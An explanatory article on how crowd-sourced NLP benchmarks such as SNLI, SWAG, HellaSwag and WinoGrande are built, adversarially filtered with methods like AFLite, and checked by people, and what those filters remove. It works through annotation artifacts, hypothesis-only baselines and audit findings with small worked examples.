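# Adversarial filtering and human checking in benchmark construction, and what they remove

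## How crowd-sourced benchmarks are built and filtered

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems. It consists of a set of items and a metric, such as the percentage of items that a system answers correctly. Each item is a question or example with a gold label, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. Many benchmarks of language ability are crowd-sourced, meaning that their builders pay many non-experts, usually through an online marketplace, to write or label the items.

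Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish a task, which is a skill such as answering questions about a passage, from a benchmark, which measures that skill on a particular sample of texts. They also explain why benchmark builders use crowdworkers. Experts cost more and tend to write items about the phenomena they already study. Everyday writing is hard to use instead because many tasks need pairs of related texts, which seldom occur naturally in a useful form.

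The unfiltered pool of candidate items usually contains many that are too easy and some that are broken, so builders filter it twice. A model-based filter removes items that are easy for models, and human checkers remove items that are ambiguous, mislabeled or badly written. Each filter also removes some items that belong in the test.

### From a photo caption to a scored item

In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus, which contains 570,152 such pairs.

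The premise, "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella," came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photos. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw this caption without the photo and was asked to write three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the caption that might be true, the worker wrote "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella." The costume may or may not be a fairy's, so the pair entered the pool as neutral.

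Workers on SNLI wrote each sentence to fit a given label. Every worker wrote a sentence for each of the three labels, so the labels are almost equally common in the dataset. Bowman and colleagues used photo captions so that both sentences in a pair would describe the same scene, which reduced ambiguity about whether they contradict each other. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they describe the same event.

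Four other workers then validated the pair by reading it and choosing a label. Two chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The writer's own label brought neutral to three votes out of five, the minimum SNLI requires for a gold label. If one of the neutral votes had gone to another label, the pair would have carried a dash in place of a gold label, and the builders would have left it out of their experiments. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) call this indirect validation in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*. The writer produces a sentence to fit a given label, the checkers choose a label for that sentence, and a mismatch flags the item. This method depends on careful checkers. Bowman and colleagues found some workers guessing at random in an early batch, so they deleted that work and restricted the job to about 30 people they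 trusted.

Finally, the builders assigned the umbrella pair to the development (dev) split, one of the dataset's three parts. SNLI has 550,152 training items, 10,000 dev items and 10,000 test items. Each caption appears in only one split, which keeps test captions out of the training data. The builders validated every dev and test item but only about 37,000 training items, so more than nine in ten training items have only the writer's label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes a similar plan for MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts. MultiNLI's extra round of labeling covered the dev and test items.

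### What the splits are for

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its answers fit the gold labels in the training split. Developers use the dev split to compare versions of the model, choose settings and decide when to stop training. Those choices gradually come to suit the dev items, so the dev score is slightly higher than the model would get on new items. Developers therefore take the final score from the test split, whose items were not used for training or for making those choices.

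Moritz Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, summarizes the method simply. Developers may do anything they like with the training set, and the resulting models are then ranked by their scores on the test set. The test score shows how well a model has learned from the training data only if both splits contain a similar mix of items. A builder who filters only one split creates a distribution mismatch, meaning that the mix of items differs between the splits.

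This arrangement suited a period when competing models all learned from the same training split. Today's large language models train on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and developers then test them on many tasks without further training. Those collections differ from one model to the next and are mostly proprietary (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*). A benchmark for such models doesn't need a training split, and many have none. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from conference papers of 2018 to 2024. It recorded 275 with only a test set, including some whose builders named no splits, and 96 with all three splits. When a benchmark has only a test set, filtering cannot create a mismatch with a training split, but it can still make the test less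 representative of the task.

### Annotation artifacts and the hypothesis-only test

People who write thousands of short sentences to order develop habits, which can leave unintended patterns in a benchmark that give away the answers. These patterns are called annotation artifacts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) give an example from SNLI in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. A worker who had to write something false about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock wrote, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a caption, and so many workers used negation that words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction.

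The other labels also show patterns. To write a true sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". To write a sentence that might be true, they added a cause or a purpose, which made neutral hypotheses longer. The instructions may have caused some of these patterns. Their worked example began with two dogs running through a field and gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment.

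The hypothesis-only test measures how much such patterns reveal. A researcher deletes every premise, trains a classifier on the remaining hypotheses and their labels, and scores it on hypotheses it has not met before. The setup in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) is typical. A pretrained language model converts the hypothesis into a list of numbers, *z*, and the classifier computes

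p = softmax(Uz + c)

where U and c are parameters learned in training, and softmax turns three raw scores into three probabilities that add up to one. Training raises the probability of the gold label. The premise appears nowhere in the calculation, so the classifier has no means of doing inference.

If SNLI's hypotheses gave nothing away, a classifier shown only the hypothesis should score about 33%, the rate for random choice among three equally common labels. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran this test in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and it scored 72% on the dev split. A classifier that picks at random on clean items still gets a third of them right, so if every item were either a complete giveaway or completely clean, a score of 72% would correspond to giveaways in about 58% of the items. Real patterns vary in strength,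 so this figure is only a rough guide. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues applied the same test to ten NLI datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) and found clear signals in six.

### Four kinds of item

For filtering, the items in a pool fall into four groups: easy through a shortcut, easy through real ability, hard but valid, and ill-formed.

The bamboo-stick item is easy because the word "not" gives models a shortcut to the answer. Gururangan and colleagues stress that such artifacts do not make an individual item incorrect, and that the problem is the overall mix of items. Other items are easy because models have the ability being tested. For example, one SNLI premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and its hypothesis is "A man smiles." A model only needs to have learned that a true description stays true when some details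 are dropped.

Both are machine-easy items, meaning items that a chosen model answers correctly, but a correct answer does not reveal how the model reached it. In the smiling man example, a model could choose the right label without using the premise, because short, general hypotheses in SNLI are usually entailments. A hypothesis-only test on the same item establishes that a shortcut exists, but not whether a model with access to both sentences relies on it. Srikanth and Rudinger made this argument in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took items that a hypothesis-only model had labeled correctly, edited the premises so that the right label changed, and found that models with the full input could still follow the change. A wider study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that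 some models do rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

Hard valid items have a clear, correct gold label that models or people often get wrong. For example, a reader needs to know something about food fights to see that people throwing tomatoes at each other are having one. Ill-formed items are ambiguous, unanswerable or mislabeled. Bowman and Dahl trace bad labels to careless annotators, unclear guidelines, and legitimate disagreement about what a text means. Their example of such disagreement is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say it doesn't, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does.

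A model's wrong answer doesn't show whether an item is hard but valid or ill-formed. For example, one SNLI item pairs a premise about an older gentleman speaking at a podium with the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". The gold label is neutral, so a model that answers entailment is marked wrong. The model may have missed a real distinction, since a man at a podium may only be introducing someone else, or most readers might agree with the model. Only a person who reads the item can judge which is the case.

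Models do not always fail on ill-formed items. For example, SNLI pairs a premise about a dog catching a treat with the hypothesis "The cat is not catching a treat" and labels the pair a contradiction, although the premise mentions no cat. A model that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction will match this doubtful label, and the item will look easy.

### Two filters with opposite tendencies

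The model-based filter is called adversarial filtering. The builder decides which items or wrong answers to remove or replace based on how well a model, called the adversary model, does on the items. In a failure screen, the builder keeps only the items that one or more models get wrong. Other versions replace wrong answer options that the model rejects too easily or, like the algorithm AFLite, delete items whose labels simple classifiers can reliably predict. All of these methods tend to make a test harder. They can also remove whatever the adversary model does well, because a correct answer looks the same whether it came from a shortcut or from ability. Bowman and Dahl warn that a test may therefore stop testing skills that the task requires.

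Filtering out items that a model can answer easily can raise the share of ill-formed items in a benchmark. Suppose a pool of 1,000 items contains 400 that are easy through a shortcut, 400 that are easy through real ability, 150 hard valid items and 50 ill-formed ones. A filter that deletes all the easy items leaves 200, including all 50 ill-formed ones, so the ill-formed share rises from 5% to 25%.

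Human checking often has the opposite effect. Builders can give workers a qualification test, plant control items with known answers, or set a minimum for annotator agreement, the share of independent annotators who give the same answer to an item. An agreement minimum removes ill-formed items, on which even an excellent system loses points by chance, but it also removes valid items that some annotators find difficult. The umbrella pair has an agreement of three in five, so a builder who required four would delete it, and the builder could not tell from the votes alone whether the two dissenters misread the captions or noticed a real ambiguity. Klie and colleagues caution against reading too much into high or low agreement, because annotators can agree on a wrong label or disagree about a sound item.

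Suppose checkers go through the same pool of 1,000 and remove 40 of the 50 ill-formed items, but also 50 of the 150 hard valid ones. The retention rate, the share of a given kind of item that survives a filter, is 20% for ill-formed items and 67% for hard valid items. Machine-easy items rise from 80% of the pool to 88% of what is left. A builder who applies both filters ends up with 110 items, 100 of them hard and valid and 10 ill-formed. Together, the filters remove all 400 items that models could answer through real ability and a third of the hard valid items that the filtering was supposed to find.

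## Replacing wrong answers that machines spot easily: SWAG and HellaSwag

The first form of adversarial filtering keeps the question and correct answer of a multiple-choice item and replaces the wrong answers. An item that was easy for machines can therefore stay in the benchmark in a harder form, whereas AFLite would delete it. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method along with a benchmark of about 113,000 items on what happens next in a video.

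Each SWAG item gives a sentence from a video caption and the opening words of the next caption, followed by four possible endings. The correct ending comes from the real caption, so the builders needed only wrong ones. People asked to write wrong endings would leave annotation artifacts like those in SNLI. A language model can generate them cheaply and in bulk, but its text has recognizable patterns, and a classifier might find the correct answer just by detecting which ending a person wrote. The filter is meant to remove those patterns.

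### The generator and discriminator loop

The method uses two models. A generator writes candidate wrong endings, and a discriminator, which is the adversary model here, learns to tell them from real ones. SWAG's generator was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. It learned from books and then from video captions, and it wrote 1,023 different endings for each question. The filter keeps nine of these per question at any moment and repeats the following steps:

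1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training the discriminator and 20% for testing it.
2. Train the discriminator on the larger part to score real endings above generated ones.
3. Score the endings in the smaller part. A wrong ending counts as easy if score(real) > score(wrong).
4. For each question in the smaller part, swap two easy endings for unused candidates that score higher than the ones they replace.
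5. Make a new random split and repeat until the discriminator's accuracy levels off.

The discriminator judges only questions it did not train on, so it has to rely on patterns that recur across the dataset. Each round uses a new random split, so every question is eventually judged, and the final items should be hard for the discriminator however the builders later divide them into training, dev and test sets.

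One SWAG question reads, "He pours the raw egg batter into the pan. He", and its real ending is "lifts the pan and moves it around to shuffle the eggs". Suppose the discriminator gives this ending a score of 0.60 and scores three wrong endings as follows (the scores are invented):

| Wrong ending | Score before | Score after one replacement |
|---|---|---|
| drops the tiny pan onto a plate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
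| stirs the dough into a kite | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| swirls the stir under the adhesive | 0.10 | removed |
| tilts the pan until the eggs cover it | unused | 0.75 |

Before the replacement, the discriminator scores the real ending highest and answers correctly. Afterwards it picks the new ending and gets the item wrong. But the new ending, also invented for this example, is a sensible thing to do with eggs. The discriminator's score measures how much an ending looks like a real caption, and a second correct ending looks very much like one. The filter therefore tends to select correct endings as wrong answers, and people have to catch them.

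SWAG's discriminator combined four small models based on style: text length, word predictability, which words appeared, and the order of common words and parts of speech. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance during filtering. Zellers and colleagues deliberately restricted it to style and did not try to filter out endings that are implausible in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose. A discriminator this simple cannot reject many endings based on the meaning of the scene, so the filter was unlikely to remove many that models could rule out through real ability. It also could not remove patterns too subtle for the four models to detect.

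### The human check

Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw each question with six endings, the real one and five that had passed the filter. They chose the best and second-best endings and marked each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish. The question stayed if the worker put the real ending in the top two, which happened 73.7% of the time. The builders dropped generated endings that the worker had ranked in the top two or called gibberish, and drew the wrong answers from the rest.

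If a worker ranked a generated ending first and the real one second, the builders made an extra training item with the generated ending as the correct answer. About 25,600 of the 73,000 training items have a machine-written correct answer. The dev and test splits, with about 20,000 items each, contain no such items.

The human check was fairly limited. Only one worker judged each question after the first 1,000. Workers rated a third of the generated endings as likely, and a likely ending could still serve as a wrong answer if the worker ranked two others above it. Even so, most of the labels seem sound. Zellers and colleagues asked five workers to choose between the gold ending and the model's choice on 100 questions that their best model had answered incorrectly. The workers preferred the gold ending 94% of the time.

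That model scored 59% on the test split, where random choice would score 25%. On a sample of 100 questions, the majority vote of five workers was right 88% of the time, and one of the paper's authors scored 85%.

### How BERT solved SWAG

SWAG appeared in August 2018. In October, *BERT* (2018) introduced a language model of the same name, whose large version scored 86.3% on SWAG's test split. The human scores come from only 100 questions and have a margin of error of about six points either way, so BERT had more or less caught up with people in two months.

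In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how this had happened. BERT beat the earlier best model with only 64 training examples, but needed about 16,000 to approach human accuracy. The researchers then retrained and tested BERT on altered versions of SWAG. Removing the context, leaving only the four endings, lowered its accuracy on the development set from 86.7% to 74.8%. Keeping the context but shuffling the words within each ending lowered it by less than 10 points. With no context and shuffled words, BERT still scored 60.4%.

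Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, ran a similar test and got 70.0% with endings alone and 80.9% with context. They also read the data and found that the generated endings still contained repeated words and other signs that a machine had written them. BERT could detect the generator's style even after filtering, though the filter's own four small models could not.

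Like the hypothesis-only test, these results don't establish how far BERT relied on the shortcut, and context did add 11 or 12 points in both studies. *CODAH* (2019) provides another kind of evidence by testing BERT on common-sense questions that people wrote to be difficult for models. After training on SWAG, BERT scored 41.3% on these questions, compared with 84.2% on SWAG itself. Some of that gap comes from CODAH being harder, because BERT reached only 67.5% on it even after training on CODAH's own questions. CODAH also shows that wrong answers written by people can contain artifacts, since a BERT model that saw only the answers got 52.2% of the questions right.

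### HellaSwag's stronger models

Zellers and colleagues responded to BERT by repeating the same filtering loop with better models. HellaSwag used GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as the generator and the large version of BERT as the discriminator.

HellaSwag first tested how much the generator mattered. With BERT as the discriminator and endings from SWAG's old generator, accuracy leveled off at about 75% despite further rounds of replacement. With GPT's endings, it fell below 30%. The filter can only choose among endings the generator has written, so if nearly all of them carry some sign that BERT can detect, there are few better ones to swap in.

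The benchmark's difficulty also depends on the strength of the discriminator. The researchers built trial versions of part of HellaSwag with weaker discriminators and then tested the large BERT on them. Filtering with the style models from SWAG barely lowered its score. Filtering with a version of BERT that had a third of the parameters lowered it to 63%, still well above the large BERT's score on the final benchmark.

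A stronger discriminator also changes what the filter removes. BERT processes the context together with each ending, so it may reject an ending because it makes no sense in that situation. HellaSwag is meant to test the ability to recognize such endings, but the loop replaces them just as it replaces endings with a telltale repeated word. SWAG's simpler discriminator was less likely to reject endings for this reason, but it left more artifacts behind.

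### Why the length of the text matters

HellaSwag combines video captions from ActivityNet, one of SWAG's two sources, with passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The WikiHow passages let the builders vary the length of the endings. Before filtering, BERT picked out the real ending 70% to 90% of the time. After filtering, its accuracy settled at about 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two sentences and 50% for three. A longer ending gives the generator more chances to make a mistake that BERT can detect, so the filter has fewer good replacements to choose from.

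Longer generated endings contain more mistakes, which help people as well as machines reject them. The two-sentence WikiHow endings averaged 41 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the ActivityNet endings averaged only 13. After filtering but before any human check, BERT scored 41.1% on the WikiHow items and people scored 93.5%. On the ActivityNet items, BERT scored 25.5%, about chance, but people scored only 60%. The filter therefore made the short endings harder for BERT partly by choosing ones that people couldn't reject either. Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences for WikiHow and called this range of lengths a "Goldilocks zone", where most generated endings are nonsense to people but the discriminator often fails to detect them.

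The zone depends on the models available at the time, because it requires a generator that makes mistakes and a discriminator that misses them. A much better generator would write mostly sensible endings, which would not work as wrong answers.

To fix the ActivityNet items, the builders ran several rounds of human checking, each time replacing the generated endings that workers found realistic. They then kept the 25,000 ActivityNet questions and 45,000 WikiHow questions on which workers were most likely to choose the real ending. Human accuracy on ActivityNet rose from 60% to 94%. BERT's accuracy roughly doubled, to 51.7% on the final ActivityNet test items. Longer training may explain part of BERT's increase, but the checking also removed the most convincing wrong endings, which were among the hardest for BERT.

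HellaSwag has 70,000 items. People scored 95.6% on a sample and BERT scored 47.3% on the test split, while the model that had led on SWAG with 59% dropped to 33.3%. The human score is high partly because the builders selected questions on which people agreed, so it is weak evidence of how well people would do on the questions the builders dropped.

### Choosing among wrong answers that people wrote

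The loop can also run on wrong answers written by people instead of a generator. *MCScript2.0* (Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal, 2019) presents a test about everyday activities, such as baking a cake, in which each question has one correct and one wrong answer. Five workers saw each question, and each could write a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The filter began with a random wrong answer for each question. In every round, it trained a simple classifier on part of the data, using only surface features such as answer length and word overlap with the text. For each remaining question, it then switched to the wrong answer that the classifier was least able to reject.

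People had written all the candidate answers, so there was no machine-written style to remove, but many of the answers were still bad. Four student assistants went through the results, replaced 2,977 wrong answers and 1,620 correct ones, and deleted 3,388 questions that were nonsensical or duplicates. People scored 97% on the remaining 19,821 questions.

The best of three models scored 72% on the new dataset, down from 80% on its predecessor, MCScript. Ostermann and colleagues also built a version without adversarial filtering and used it to estimate that the filter caused about two thirds of the drop, with a new way of collecting questions causing the rest. The classifier used in the filter lost the most, falling from 79% to 61%. The filter has at most five wrong answers per question to choose from, far fewer than SWAG's had, so it cannot lower scores as much.

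### What an audit of HellaSwag found

HellaSwag became one of the most widely used tests of language models, which makes the quality of its items important. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to review all 10,042 items in the dev split. They told it which ending carried the gold label. It reported these problems:

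| Problem reported by Claude | All items | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical question | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Ungrammatical wrong ending | 39.4% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| Nonsensical wrong ending | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Other endings as good as the gold one | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No plausible ending | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Gold label on the wrong ending | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

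The filter did not cause all of these problems. The ungrammatical ActivityNet questions come from the original video captions. Chizhov and colleagues blame GPT for them, but GPT wrote only the wrong endings. The nonsensical wrong endings are partly intentional, since the builders wanted endings that people would find ridiculous. Chizhov and colleagues object that many are nonsense in any context, so a model can reject them without using the question.

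The generator produced the ungrammatical wrong endings, and neither the filter nor the workers removed them. The other predictable side effect is wrong endings that are as good as the correct one. These are about twice as common among the ActivityNet items, which fits the earlier finding about short endings.

Claude's figure of 21% for equally good endings is probably too high. If two endings are equally good, people should choose the gold one about half the time. The majority vote of HellaSwag's human testers missed the gold ending on only 4.4% of questions, so at most about 9% of items could have such ties. Claude may have counted endings that were acceptable but slightly worse.

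Chizhov and colleagues' audit also tested whether the style of machine-written endings still reveals the answer, by running ten models on the dev items with the question removed. All ten scored well above chance. Alibaba's mid-sized Qwen 2.5 32B chose the correct ending for about 62% of the items without the question and 84% with it. On 18% of the items, all ten models were right without the question, which would almost never happen by guessing. Length is one of the clues. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 72% when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong ending was.

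On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same when the question was removed. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag does not accurately measure common-sense reasoning and that nobody should use it in its current state. The evidence for a shortcut is strong, but an unchanged choice doesn't prove that a model ignores the question. The ending that best fits the question will often also be the most sensible one on its own, and including the question still raised Qwen's score by 22 points.

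### GoldenSwag and current scores

Chizhov and colleagues released GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag's dev split. They removed items with bad grammar, nonsensical questions, doubtful labels, several good endings or endings of very different lengths. They then removed another 1,076 items that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the question. Only 1,525 of the 10,042 items remained, 98.2% of them from WikiHow. The cleaning kept 22% of the WikiHow items but less than 1% of the ActivityNet items, so it also removed nearly everything about videos.

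The larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and the smaller ones scored lower. When the question was removed, the smaller models scored below chance. But Chizhov and colleagues had deleted many of the items that these same models got right without the question, so the low scores aren't good evidence that the artifacts are gone. It would be fairer to test a model that wasn't used in the filtering.

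In 2019, Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from existing models that reaching human-level accuracy on HellaSwag would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics processor, unless algorithms improved. Models came close to that accuracy within six years. In the 2025 audit, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 92% when it saw all four endings and gave the number of the best one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports scores between 85.7% and 88.0% for three of DeepSeek's base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. These models answered without any examples in the prompt, whereas BERT had been trained on HellaSwag's training split.

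Scores from different reports are hard to compare, because the method of scoring makes a large difference. Instead of asking for a number, a tester can compute the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of each ending,

L = (1/n) Σ log P(token *t* | everything before it)

where n is the number of tokens, and count the ending with the highest L as the model's answer. Qwen scored 84% by this method, eight points less than when it compared the endings side by side. Many developers also report results on the dev split, because HellaSwag's builders withheld the test split to keep it out of training data. With gaps of this size between scoring methods, and several percent of the gold labels in doubt, a difference of one or two points between leading models on HellaSwag means very little.

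## Deleting items that a model can predict: AFLite

AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering, deletes whole items from a dataset and leaves the others unchanged. It can therefore filter a dataset like SNLI, where the three possible answers never change. The filtering loop behind SWAG and HellaSwag can't, because it needs a supply of alternative wrong answers. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite to build a common-sense test of the same name. Le Bras and colleagues then developed a theory of the method and tried it on existing benchmarks. AFLite also takes less computation than the earlier loop. The HellaSwag loop had to retrain BERT in every round, whereas AFLite uses a large model once, at the start, and then trains only very small classifiers.

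### Representation bias and the predictability score

AFLite works on a numerical summary of each item, called its features. To get features for SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a random 10% of the training items and set those items aside. They then ran the other items through RoBERTa and recorded the values from its last layer before the output. The features stay fixed during filtering.

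The next step is to measure how well these features predict the gold labels in a set of items S. Hold out a random group of items T, train a simple classifier on the features and labels of the rest, and check its accuracy on T. The representation bias of S is the average of this accuracy over all the ways of choosing T:

R(S) = average over T of [accuracy on T of a classifier trained on S without T]

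The ideal filter would find the subset of at least n items with the lowest representation bias. Training a model on the features of some of those items would help it as little as possible on the rest.

Nobody can compute this ideal subset for a dataset of realistic size. There are about 10^299 ways to hold out half of a set of 1,000 items, and each would need its own classifier. The set also has about 10^301 subsets to compare.

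Le Bras and colleagues get around the first problem by rewriting the average as a sum over items. The predictability score p(i) is the chance that a classifier labels item i correctly when i is in the held-out group. If all the held-out groups have the same size and are equally likely, then

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ p(i)

where |S| is the number of items in S. The representation bias is therefore the mean predictability score, and a few dozen random held-out groups are enough to estimate it.

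The second problem remains because the scores depend on each other. Deleting an item changes what the classifiers learn, which changes the scores of the remaining items. The n items with the lowest initial scores may therefore not be the best subset of size n. AFLite approximates the best subset by deleting the most predictable items a slice at a time.

### The greedy algorithm

AFLite is called a greedy algorithm because it makes the deletions that look best in each round and never reverses them. It works as follows:

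1. Divide the remaining items at random into t training items and a held-out group. Train a linear classifier, which simply adds up weighted features, and record its predictions for the held-out items.
2. Repeat this m times with new random divisions.
3. Compute each item's predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Find the items that score at least τ, and delete the k highest-scoring ones, or all of them if there are fewer than k.
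5. Start again from step 1. Stop when a round deletes fewer than k items, or when only the target number n is left.

For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues used m = 64 divisions, t = 50,000 training items, slices of k = 10,000 items and a threshold of τ = 0.75. Removing one slice per round, it takes roughly 40 rounds to get from about half a million items to the final 92,000. Smaller slices would keep the scores more up to date but require more rounds, so the choice of k depends on the computing budget.

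Suppose a pool contains only five SNLI items, with k = 2, τ = 0.75 and n = 2. Each item has 20 held-out predictions per round, so a score of 0.95 means that 19 were correct.

| Hypothesis | Gold label | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is not catching a treat | contradiction | 0.95 | deleted |
| A man smiles | entailment | 0.90 | deleted |
| The man is prepared for his photo | entailment | 0.80 | 0.65 |
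| The people are having a food fight | entailment | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| A man giving a speech | neutral | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Three items pass the threshold in round 1, but the slice holds only two, so AFLite deletes the cat item and the smiling man item. In round 2, the classifiers can no longer learn from "A man smiles" that short statements about a man are usually entailed, and the photo item's score drops to 0.65. No item now passes the threshold, so the algorithm stops with three items left. The representation bias has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50. A filter that deleted everything above 0.75 at once would have deleted the photo item as well.

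The scores in the table are invented, but AFLite did delete the first two items and keep the other three when Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI.

### How far scores fell

Le Bras and colleagues applied the filter to the training and dev items of SNLI so that the two splits would still match. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original dev items, but 62.6% when it was trained and tested on filtered data.

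The filtered training set is less than a fifth of the original size, which could lower the score by itself. As a control, the researchers trained RoBERTa on 92,000 randomly chosen items, and it scored 88.3%. The smaller training set therefore accounts for about 4 of the 30 points. The rest comes from the choice of items, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of harder dev items from that of training data with fewer easy patterns.

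They also tried a filter that ranked the items with one model and deleted the most predictable ones in a single pass. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the resulting dataset, which was the same size as AFLite's, so AFLite's repeated rounds lowered the score by almost another 10 points. They count this in AFLite's favor, but it shows only that the remaining items are harder for RoBERTa, and the score would also fall if the filter deleted more good items.

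Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering. Le Bras and colleagues calculated it from the labels that SNLI's workers had already given the dev items. The gold label is the majority choice among those labels, so the figure mostly measures agreement, and the drop means that the share of dissenting labels rose from about 12% to 22%. This is consistent with *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, in which Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with 18 adversary models and found that it keeps a disproportionate number of items with low annotator agreement.

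RoBERTa scored 4.5 points higher than people before the filtering and 15 points lower afterwards. That reversal is weak evidence that the original benchmark had overstated RoBERTa's ability, because the filter deleted items whose labels RoBERTa's features predicted, and so was bound to lower RoBERTa's score more than people's. Similarly, a filter that deleted the items on which people agree would have lowered people's score more.

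AFLite had similar effects on other datasets. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.2%. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, it fell from 93.7% to 77.7%. One version of the paper by Le Bras and colleagues swaps the two datasets in its table. The figures here follow the paper's text, and the accuracies before filtering are close to the usual RoBERTa scores in *MPNet* (2020), which are 90.2% for MultiNLI and 94.7% for QNLI.

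Le Bras and colleagues also filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and kept 40% of the training images. Training on these images instead of the full set reduced the accuracy of the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 from 84.4% to 63.5%, compared with 78.8% after training on a random 40%. The remaining images were more varied, including a cocoon for the monarch butterfly and birds in unusual poses for the chickadee. These are correct and useful test images, but a test made up mostly of such images would be a poor measure of how well a classifier recognizes an ordinary photo of a butterfly.

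### Does predictable mean spurious?

AFLite measures only whether a simple classifier can predict a label from the features. Le Bras and colleagues describe it as a way of removing spurious biases, meaning patterns that happen to match the labels in one dataset but have nothing to do with the task. How well it identifies these patterns depends on what the features contain.

The researchers first tested the idea on artificial data, where they knew which clues were spurious. They placed points of two classes in concentric circles, which no straight line could separate, and gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class. A linear classifier could succeed only by using these extra features. On the dataset with the widest gap between the circles, AFLite removed most of this shortcut and left the real task largely intact. The linear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 50.7%,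 about chance, while the accuracy of a more flexible classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

This worked because the linear classifiers inside AFLite could not do the real task, so anything they predicted had to come from the shortcut. That does not hold for SNLI, where the classifiers use features from a RoBERTa model that takes both sentences as input and has already been trained on about 50,000 NLI items. Most of the comparison between the sentences happens before RoBERTa's last layer, so a linear classifier on top of that layer can use the result. A high predictability score then means little more than that a lightly trained RoBERTa would get the item right. If a model could identify entailment perfectly, its features would predict every correct label, and even a flawless dataset would have a "representation bias" of 100%.

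Results with weaker adversary models help to separate the two effects. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI three times, with features from RoBERTa, from BERT, and from ESIM, an older neural network for NLI. Each time they retrained RoBERTa on the filtered data, once with both sentences and once with only the hypothesis:

| Source of the features | Training items kept | RoBERTa, both sentences | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | Human accuracy |
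|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 550,000 | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| ESIM | 138,000 | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 109,000 | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

Filtering with ESIM removed most of the giveaways in the hypotheses, since it cut the hypothesis-only score by 18 points. RoBERTa's advantage from having the premise grew from about 21 points to 25. A filter against annotation artifacts should have roughly these effects. Using RoBERTa instead of ESIM as the adversary cut the hypothesis-only score by only another 5 points, but it cut the score with both sentences by 16, so the advantage from having the premise shrank to 14 points. Filtering with RoBERTa, the strongest adversary, therefore deleted many items that RoBERTa could solve only by using the premise.

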